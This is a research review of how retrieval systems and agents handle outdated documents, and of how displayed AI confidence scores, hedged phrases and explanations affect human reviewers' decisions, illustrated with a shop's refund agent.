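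Old and new versions of a fact match a question almost equally well, so similarity scores don't show which one still applies. Yadav measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted a stored fact were on average slightly more similar to it (0.81) than rewordings of it were (0.80), because changing one number is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested searches on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Ranking by similarity put an outdated version first 53% of the time.

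### Ranking by recency

A common remedy adds a bonus for recent documents:

score = w × similarity + (1 − w) × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Here w is the weight on similarity, and the half-life is the time the bonus takes to halve. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) uses a weight of 0.7 and a half-life of 14 days for security logs, and recommends a longer half-life for stable documents. The invented search below uses the same weight with a half-life of 90 days.

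| Page | Similarity | Age in days | 0.5^(age ÷ 90) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift guide that repeats "60 days" | 0.80 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| New returns page (30 days) | 0.84 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Old returns page (60 days) | 0.85 | 360 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Sale exclusions, still in force | 0.82 | 720 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The new returns page scores 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.74 and overtakes the old one, as intended. But a marketing employee copied the old limit into a gift guide last month, and the guide now ranks first. The sale exclusions drop to last place because nobody has needed to change them for two years. An agent that reads only the top three pages would have seen the exclusions if they were ranked by similarity, but the recency formula replaces them with the gift guide.

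Grofsky tested the formula with five searches on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Similarity alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. The formula did so in two searches with the default settings and in three with more weight on recency. However, the heavier weight cut the share of relevant results in the top ten from 84% to 68%. On a collection of computer logon records, the default settings failed in both searches and retuned settings succeeded in both, so a shop can't simply copy another team's settings. Grofsky also counted the newest relevant document as the right one, so the test can't detect errors like the one with the gift guide.

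Page owners can make old content look new by accident or on purpose. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that fixing a typo can reset a page's "last updated" date. They also showed that language models respond to dates even when no formula builds dates into the ranking. They added invented dates to passages, giving the newest to the lowest-ranked, and asked seven models to rank the passages by relevance. Individual passages moved by as many as 95 places out of 100. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the steadiest, GPT-4o, moved passages by only about two places on average.

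### When an outdated document overturns a right answer

Outdated documents can do harm even when the model can answer correctly without them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent that had required courts to defer to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the old answer, the current answer, and a short dated statement supporting each answer.

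Ahmed and colleagues asked every question twice, first without a document and then with the outdated one. They counted an answer as overturned if the model was right the first time but failed to give the current answer the second time:

overturned rate = overturned answers ÷ answers that were right without the document

Questions that the model got wrong on its own don't count, so the rate measures only the harm done by the document.

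GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without help, depending on the field. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The rates were much lower in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small. Among four open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the rates ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, both for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

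The wording of the prompt strongly affects these figures. The prompt for the open models called the document "most current" and told them to follow it if it conflicted with what they knew. Without that label or instruction, an outdated document overturned 37% of the smaller Qwen model's correct medical answers and 30% of the smaller Llama model's. Adding only the instruction raised these rates to 75% and 66%. A shop would normally give its agent a similar instruction, because the agent is supposed to apply the shop's policy. The refund agent also has no prior knowledge of that policy to check the page against.

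The models followed current documents just as readily. On the medical questions, a current document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that six open models had got wrong without any document. The models therefore used evidence well, but followed it whether or not it still applied.

Asking the model whether a document is outdated is of limited help. The smaller Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When it answered the questions in a separate prompt, the outdated documents still overturned 35 of 53 right answers. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios about an assistant's memories of its user, also found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and then fail to apply the update.

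Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep outdated documents away from the model by including recency in the search ranking. Each search covered one current and two outdated documents. The ranking gave equal weight to similarity and the document's year, with a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement. With correct dates, this lowered the rate of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two fields, but 53% to 61% of answers were still spoiled. Without dates, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the ranking never selected the current document, so it did worse than similarity alone.

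### Stating when a rule ended

For 50 of the reversals, official sources gave a clear date on which the earlier guidance stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues used these to test whether models could tell when a document was still valid. They kept the document, question, answer options and instructions the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, setting it once before the guidance ended and once after. In the refund case, this would mean showing the agent the 60-day page and asking for the limit twice, once with the date given as 15 September and once as 1 December.

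The score is the share of old answers the model gives for dates when the guidance applied, minus the share it gives for dates after the guidance ended. A model that always switches at the right time scores 100 points, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
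| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The two large models rarely switched when given only dates, but almost always switched if the prompt stated when the guidance had ended.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use ordinary dates to judge whether evidence still applies. Part of the difficulty is missing information. The date in "written in December 2025" doesn't show that a rule ended in October 2026, so the model would have to know about the change from its training. Stating the end date reduces the task to comparing two dates, which ordinary software can do before the agent reads anything. This would also avoid the weaker results of small models.

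The search method in Xu's (2026) *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* records when each passage starts and stops being valid, and gives it a time score of only 0.05 outside that period. On 60 questions about past dates, such as what a limit had been on a given day, searching by similarity alone found the right version 1.7% of the time. Adding the time score raised this to 71.7%. Xu generated the test policies from templates, with clear version histories that few real document collections have.

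Dates help much more when the agent sees both the old and new versions of a fact. In one of Murshed's tests, the model received up to five stored statements, including both versions. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B gave the current answer 33% of the time, even though the current version came first in nearly every list. With the year beside each statement, it was right 98% of the time. The newer statement is evidence that the older one has been replaced, which a single old document can't provide.

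Even so, the old version can lead a model to the wrong answer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the list held the newest version and three unrelated statements. Replacing one unrelated statement with the old version cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The new facts were invented, and the old ones often matched common knowledge, such as who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. This probably made the old facts harder to ignore than a shop's old returns limit would be. Removing a replaced page from the agent's search is still safer than relying on the agent to discount it.

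### Memory that marks replaced facts

Some agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes can accumulate several versions of a fact with no one maintaining them. Developers have built memory systems that try to retire the old versions automatically.

Yadav's system, MemStrata, stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "returns policy, limit, 60 days". When a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, MemStrata ends the old value's validity period and stops retrieving it. Yadav, who sells the system, tested it on four sets of 20 to 30 simple changes in software projects, using sentences that were identical except for the changed value. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0% to 3% of the time with MemStrata. On less regular text, MemStrata extracted facts correctly only about 44% of the time.

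The software must first recognise that two statements concern the same fact. Murshed found that a method that matched full names ranked the current version first for 97% of facts when every statement repeated the full name, but for only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A shop's notes could cause the same problem by calling the returns policy "the 60-day rule" in one place and "send-back time" in another.

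Marking a fact as out of date doesn't guarantee that an agent will get the current one. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system that marks replaced facts as invalid. It detected 157 of 179 replacements, but its default search didn't use the marks and returned the current version first only 35% of the time. A search that used them returned the current version first 83% of the time. Another system, Mem0, returned no validity dates at all, so an interface built on it would have none to display.

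These systems also need a reliable way to tell which version is newer. Methods that overwrite old facts usually rely on the order in which statements arrive. When Murshed made the newer statement arrive first for a quarter of the facts, one such method's accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. Ranking by date was unaffected by that change, but its accuracy fell from 93% to 48% when Murshed shuffled the dates. A shop could end up with statements in the wrong order if it imports old emails into its agent's memory, or with wrong dates if a file transfer resets the date on every page.

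### When an old fact returns

Suppose the agent's memory lists the 60-day limit, followed by the 30-day limit. If the agent reopens the old returns page, it adds "60 days" as the newest entry, although the limit is still 30 days. If the shop had instead brought back the 60-day limit for Christmas, the memory would contain the same sequence, but 60 days would be right.

In a later paper, *When Old Facts Return* (2026), Yadav proves that no fixed rule can get both cases right if its only input is the subject, the value and the order of the statements. The two histories give the rule identical input, so it must return the same answer for both, but the right answers differ. A better model wouldn't help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart.

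Yadav measured the effect on 130 changes taken from software projects. With the memory system, 98.5% of answers were right after an ordinary change. Accuracy fell to 10.8% after the system reread each old statement. A guard that never restores a retired value brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it would reject the shop's Christmas extension. Yadav didn't test any real reversals, and added the guard after seeing the system fail on the same cases.

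Recording where a change came from solves this problem. A notice from the shop's policy team could restore the 60-day limit, while opening an old page that states the limit would only record that the system had seen it there. The system also has to check that the notice is genuine, or any page labelled as a correction could change the policy.

### What a source-date label can claim

A label should state only what the shop's records support:

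| Label | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "Last edited 6 December 2025" | The page's edit history |
| "Opened by the agent 1 December 2026" | The log of the agent's tools |
| "In force from 1 January 2026" | An entry by the team that owns the policy |
| "Replaced on 1 October 2026" | The same team's entry, with a link to the new page |
| "No end date recorded" | A search of the policy records |

An edit date doesn't justify calling a policy "current" or "up to date". Neither does an empty end-date field, since the policy team may have forgotten to fill it in. If the team keeps the end dates complete, the software can compare them with the order date and display "60-day limit ended 1 October; boots ordered 12 October". The reviewer could then see the mistake without working out which date matters.

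No published experiment seems to have tested whether labels like these help reviewers catch outdated answers. The closest studies tested other aids. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) examined source and confidence indicators in chatbots, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared full source texts, retrieved passages and model-written explanations. The experiments on dates in this area measured how models use them, and reviewers may use them quite differently. The shop could test the labels by giving reviewers drafts based on replaced and current pages, labeling half of each kind, and counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

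## Does showing a confidence score improve people's decisions?

People are more likely to follow AI advice when its confidence score is high than when it is low, but this doesn't always improve their decisions. A high score on wrong advice can make decisions worse, and even an accurate score does little for someone who can't do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure.

### How researchers test a displayed score

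In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees an AI's answer to the same question, and then gives a final answer. The first answer records what the person would have decided without help. Researchers either show the AI's confidence to only some participants, or show it to everyone and vary how accurate that confidence is.

Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. If a participant's first answers match the AI's in 70 of 100 cases, and the participant switches in 15 of the other 30, agreement is 85% and switching is 50%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, consider switching the stricter measure of trust, because agreement also counts cases in which the person already had the same answer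 as the AI.

Switching to the AI's answer more often doesn't always improve decisions. If a confidence score leads a participant to switch in five more cases of a yes-or-no task, accuracy rises only if the AI was right in at least three of them.

Researchers may also ask people how sure they are of their own answers, before and after they see the advice. A shop would also welcome a score that let reviewers work faster without making more mistakes, but experimenters often control the pace. For example, Zhang and colleagues made participants wait 10 seconds before submitting each answer, to encourage them to pay attention.

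### Accurate labels and misleading ones

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4. They then saw an AI's advice, with a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change both their answer and their rating. They also rated how useful the advice was.

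The "AI" was a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly. That was still better than people working alone, who were right only about 26% of the time in a pilot study. Fregosi and colleagues called a confidence label calibrated if it matched whether the advice was right, and miscalibrated if it didn't.

| Label | Advice and stated confidence | Puzzles | Change in accuracy, first to final answer | Appropriate reliance | Usefulness (1 to 4) |
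|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Right and high, or wrong and low | 8 | +20 points | 0.47 | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated | Wrong and high, or right and low | 7 | +2 points | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Medium | Right or wrong, always medium | 5 | An increase | 0.43 | 2.24 |

The 95% intervals for the two accuracy gains were 18 to 23 points and, with miscalibrated labels, 0 to 4 points, so people shown miscalibrated labels gained almost nothing from the advice. The measure of appropriate reliance includes cases in which people resisted wrong advice, used right advice to correct themselves, or already agreed with the AI and changed their confidence in the right direction.

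Misleading labels caused two kinds of mistake. Some participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice, with an odds ratio of 0.46 when the label showed high confidence and 0.14 when it showed low. Others kept a wrong answer despite right advice, with an odds ratio of 0.53 for high confidence and 5.96 for low. A value above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it, so a low-confidence label led most people to ignore advice that would have corrected them.

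The 20-point gain is probably more than a real score could produce. In the calibrated group, high-confidence advice was always right and low-confidence advice was always wrong. Calibration usually means something much weaker. System B in the first section is perfectly calibrated, yet a reviewer who followed its marks would approve a few bad drafts and reject many good ones.

Every participant saw a label on every puzzle, so the experiment can't show that labels are better than no labels. Everyone also got the same advice and label for each puzzle, in the same order, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the puzzles themselves.

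### When following the score doesn't help

Zhang and colleagues compared people who saw a model's confidence scores with people who didn't. Their 72 participants read eight facts about a person from US census data, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they worked through 40 more, spread evenly across the model's confidence range of 50% to 100%. The model's scores closely matched its real accuracy, and participants learned the right answer after every case.

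When participants saw the model's confidence scores, they switched to its answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%, as intended. Without the scores, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its answer. But showing the scores did not make participants' final answers significantly more accurate.

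Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence range. A low score therefore encouraged people to trust their own answers on cases where those answers were no better than the model's. A high score encouraged them to follow the model on easy cases, where they usually agreed with it already. The study had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

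The refund reviewer could face the same problem. Suppose the reviewer uses System B, accepts its 60 high-marked drafts (57 of which are right) and makes a fresh decision on each of the other 40. The outcome depends on how good those decisions are:

| What the reviewer does with the 40 low-marked drafts | Accuracy on those 40 | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 57.5% | 80 |
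| Guesses | 50% | 77 |
| Relies on a rough memory of the policy | 57.5% | 80 |
| Knows the policy well | 80% | 89 |
| Opens the order and the policy records | 95% | 95 |

The scores are the same in every row. They help only if the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, or can look it up.

The extra knowledge also has to matter for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues told half their participants that the model didn't use marital status, which the participants could see. This made no significant difference to how often they switched, and their final answers were no better overall. But leaving out marital status made the model only about one point less accurate, so knowing it gave people little advantage.

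### What the meta-analysis found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered a great deal. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better of the two. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI had the same accuracy:

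| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to override the AI. This is still a hypothesis, but it would fit the refund table.

Their result on confidence displays is weaker evidence than it may seem. It comes from comparing experiments that showed confidence with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Averaging over many displays could also hide opposite effects if accurate scores improved decisions and misleading ones made them worse.

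Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, found effects in both directions in one experiment. They had 135 people sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, with help from one of three image classifiers. About half saw the classifier's confidence, while the others saw only its top answer.

| Classifier's accuracy compared with people's | Effect of display on odds of a right final answer | Effect of display on odds of switching |
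|---|---|---|
| Lower | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Similar | No significant change | 41% higher |
| Higher | 14% higher | 30% lower |

For a group that would be right 75% of the time without the display, these changes would bring accuracy to about 70% with the weakest classifier and 77% with the strongest. Advice from each of the three classifiers improved people's answers on average, but the display made the weakest classifier's advice less helpful.

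The weakest classifier also had the least accurate confidence scores. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that these scores misled people, but they couldn't separate the effects of poor calibration and a weak classifier. The display also shaded all the categories the classifier rated as plausible, so some participants may have switched to its second-ranked category.

These opposite results would partly cancel out in an average, so a team that found no overall benefit from a display should check whether it improves decisions on one type of request and worsens them on another.

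### Scores compared with evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 paid participants eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI's right verdicts and its wrong verdicts were each split evenly between high and low certainty, so the score gave no information about whether the AI was right. Participants still used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low.

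But the difference between right and wrong verdicts was larger. Participants used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones. Following the score could not have produced that gap. The documents probably explain most of it. People reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%, and almost everyone opened at least one document.

The experiment also varied the explanation that came with the score. Some people saw reasons for the AI's verdict, some saw reasons for its uncertainty, and others saw only a restatement of the verdict and score. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict. However, 55% to 57% of people who saw either kind of reason opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw only the restatement.

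Everyone in this study saw a score and could open the documents, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do without either one. It also made checking unusually easy by putting the documents in the same window as the verdict. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. A refund reviewer who has to search a separate system for the returns policy may depend more on the score.

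### Warnings from a model's own uncertainty

The labels in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment came from a script. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared ideal warnings with warnings that an AI agent could produce itself. Its 210 participants judged recorded moves by an agent that placed puzzle pieces following a person's instructions. They read the agent's message and said whether they would accept the move or step in. The agent had chosen the wrong piece in about 64% of these moves.

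| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Added description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with warnings only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with warnings based on the model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

In a study by Poelitz and colleagues, people who saw only the original message accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. The best warnings more than halved the acceptance of wrong moves. But the researchers used the right answers, which a working system wouldn't have, to put warnings on about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

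About 69% of the moves marked by warnings based on the model's own uncertainty were wrong, barely more than the 64% among all moves. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a warning, while people who saw the same moves with only a description accepted 87%. Compared with a description alone, these warnings did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones, and the estimated effect was negative.

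The model's stated uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.50 on the moves in this study, similar to the values Oh and colleagues reported for simulated retail service. If the shop showed its reviewers a signal that weak, they would probably hesitate over many good drafts and still approve many bad ones.

### Learning what a score is worth

With practice, people can learn to correct for confidence scores that are too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common color in a cloud of moving dots. The colors were in fact equally common, so the AI's score was the only useful clue. Participants made 50 judgements and were told after each one whether the AI had been "right".

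| AI's scores | Accuracy in first 10 judgements | Accuracy in last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (a high score meant the AI was probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated scores caught up with those who saw standard ones. They had learned to correct the scores in their heads, roughly as a rescaling formula would. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people who saw them failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 judgements, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

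Some agents produce reversed scores, as Bouchard and Chauhan found in airline service. Most reviewers would trust such a score at first, and many might never discover that it was reversed.

The conditions in this experiment were ideal for learning. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time, and feedback arrived within seconds. But a reviewer may learn about a wrong refund weeks later, or never, because a customer who received too much money is unlikely to complain. With less informative scores and little feedback, reviewers would need far more than 50 drafts to learn what a score means.

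Reviewers also judge the agent by its record. According to Poelitz and colleagues, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but that the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. After a long run of good drafts, a reviewer might therefore approve one with a low confidence score. This would be reasonable if the score had proved uninformative, but a mistake if it had been a good guide.

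### How a displayed score changes people's own confidence

A displayed score can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people the same kind of income prediction task that Zhang and colleagues had used. Participants did 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. They rated their confidence in each prediction, and in the middle stage they did so before seeing the AI's answer to that case. The AI was right on 80% of those cases, and its displayed confidence also averaged 80%.

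While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%. Some who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, and some who started out less confident became more so. Their confidence was still closer to the AI's in the final stage, when they no longer had the AI. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

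Although their confidence changed, participants' accuracy did not change significantly across the stages. They were right about 64% of the time without help. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to 80% made them even more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17, but this relationship was not detectable in the later stages.

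Overconfidence can make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each additional point in a person's initial confidence lowered by about 42% the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy reached only about 50% after they saw its answers. Explanations did not raise their accuracy further.

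Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among the people the AI advised. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to reject right advice more often (correlation 0.34) and to have lower final accuracy (−0.22), but they also tended to follow wrong advice less often (−0.23). These correlations are modest and don't prove that the change in confidence caused the errors.

In the shop, a reviewer who sees confidence scores of 90% all morning may become surer of decisions made without the agent's help. That could affect whether they look up a policy or ask a colleague. Telling reviewers whether their own decisions were right should help, since Li and colleagues found that such feedback after each case weakened the effect. With feedback, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's no longer differed significantly between the first and final stages.

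The experiment had no group that worked with the AI without seeing its confidence, so part of the change could have come from practice or from simply having an AI partner. Li and colleagues think imitation is the most likely explanation, because earlier experiments found that people who make decisions together also become more alike in confidence.

### From paid participants to professional reviewers

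Most participants in these experiments were paid online workers without special knowledge of the task. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also included studies of doctors and students, and found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and AI performed together. However, it included too few studies to test whether particular combinations of factors mattered, so it doesn't show whether a displayed score affects a doctor in the same way as an online worker.

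A newer analysis did find that online crowdworkers gained less from AI help than other participants did. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Because crowdworkers gained less, experiments with them may underestimate how much AI helps a shop's staff. But this comparison is between different experiments and concerns AI help in general, so it doesn't show that staff would gain more from confidence scores.

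Reviewers will probably also tend to follow high scores, because people did so in tasks as different as logic puzzles and fact-checking. The effect on accuracy is much harder to predict. Unlike someone guessing a stranger's income, an experienced reviewer knows the shop's exceptions and can open the order history or ask the customer a question, so the reviewer has more ways to use a low score.

Scores could also be less effective at work, where people may review for much longer than they did in these studies. Li and Steyvers' participants took a median of 9 minutes, Poelitz and colleagues' took about 24, and Zhang and colleagues' took about half an hour. These sessions were too short to show whether people still notice a score after several hours or several thousand drafts.

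Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they would be for an agent that gets 97% of simple refunds right. The AI was wrong in about 20% of cases in Li and colleagues' experiment, half in Fregosi and colleagues' and 64% in Poelitz and colleagues'. The refund agent's reviewer would see about three errors in 100 drafts, and so would have less reason to stay alert and fewer chances to learn whether low confidence scores predict errors.

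The order of work also differs from refund review. Fregosi, Zhang, Tejeda Lemus and their colleagues all had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Warren and colleagues describe this as a known way to reduce overreliance, because it makes people think about the case first. A refund reviewer normally starts with a finished draft and its score, so these experiments may underestimate how often a high score would lead a reviewer to approve a mistake.

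## Does it matter whether confidence appears as a number, a phrase or a highlight?

People respond differently to the same uncertainty depending on how it is presented. Hedged phrases usually make them more cautious and longer explanations make them more trusting, while highlighted words have had both effects. Few of these approaches have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

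To show its reviewer a doubt about the return window, the shop could print "57.5%" beside the draft, begin a note with "I'm not sure, but", score each step of the agent's reasoning, or shade "60 days" in red. *U-Lens* (2026) groups such displays into numbers, graphics and words. Any of them can change how often people accept the AI's answers overall, but a display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between their acceptance rates for the two.

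### "I'm not sure, but..."

Later studies borrowed much of their design from an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the web. One group worked without AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

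In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a personal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
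| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Personal hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that were not significant. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is weak evidence that personal hedges work better than impersonal ones.

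Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. With a personal hedge, acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 89%, and acceptance of wrong ones fell from 56% to 48%. With an impersonal hedge, acceptance fell from 95% to 83% for right answers and from 67% to 52% for wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong answers widened by about four or five points, although this analysis was exploratory. Because the hedges were random, any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones must have come from what participants did next. Participants reported using a web search for 34% of the answers with a personal hedge and 23% of those without one.

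Personal hedges may also have made people warier of answers without one. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67% of wrong answers, while those who saw personal hedges accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers. Those who saw personal hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

Extra caution helped in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the shop put an impersonal hedge on 100 refund drafts, 80 of them correct, and its reviewers changed their behaviour as much as these participants did, they would accept about nine fewer correct drafts and three fewer wrong ones. This might be worthwhile if reviewers checked those drafts more closely, but not if they refused the refunds. The shop should save hedges for drafts that a tested signal marks as doubtful, and put them in a note to the reviewer so they don't end up in the customer's reply.

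### The same phrase from different systems

People can interpret the same phrase differently depending on how the AI usually talks. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. They saw each question but only the opening words of the reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later.

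Zhou and colleagues compared two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases. One also used very confident phrases, and the other also used doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the generally doubtful agent. For "I'm pretty sure it's...", the difference was 20%. In another test, a friendly opening such as "I'm happy to help!" also increased reliance on the phrase that followed. Switching to a new model could therefore change how a shop's reviewers interpret a familiar phrase.

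A phrase the model picks itself may not reflect its uncertainty. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that the uncertainty people associate with a phrase doesn't always match the model's internal uncertainty when it writes that phrase. Software could instead choose the phrase from a measured score.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from three models, with text that included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, and gave lower estimates when the phrase was less confident.

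The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, as calculated from token probabilities. These estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than those of 122 other people who had seen the models' ordinary explanations. But participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the AI. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

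Nobody in this experiment used a system whose phrases always matched its confidence. People might respond differently to such a system if they adjust to an agent's usual tone, as they did in the trivia game.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the text. For one model, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones and 9 for answers with only a confidence phrase. Participants thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer.

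Longer explanations raised participants' trust but did not help them tell which answers were right. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, and the analysis favoured there being no real difference.

People's estimates also separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well than the models' own confidence, which was calculated from token probabilities. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence. The explanations sounded convincing whether or not the model assigned its answer a high probability.

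A refund agent that explains its reasoning in three paragraphs could therefore seem more reliable than one that explains it in a sentence. The shop could limit the note's length and use the space for things the reviewer can check, such as the order number and the relevant line of the policy.

### Confident phrases in four languages

A shop that serves several countries can't assume that translated phrases have the same effect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play a similar trivia game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each of the three languages. Again, they saw only the opening phrase, not the answer.

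The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used a very confident phrase. Multiplying this error rate by how often people relied on such phrases gives a rough measure of risk.

| Language | Reliance on very confident phrases | Error rate with such phrases | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
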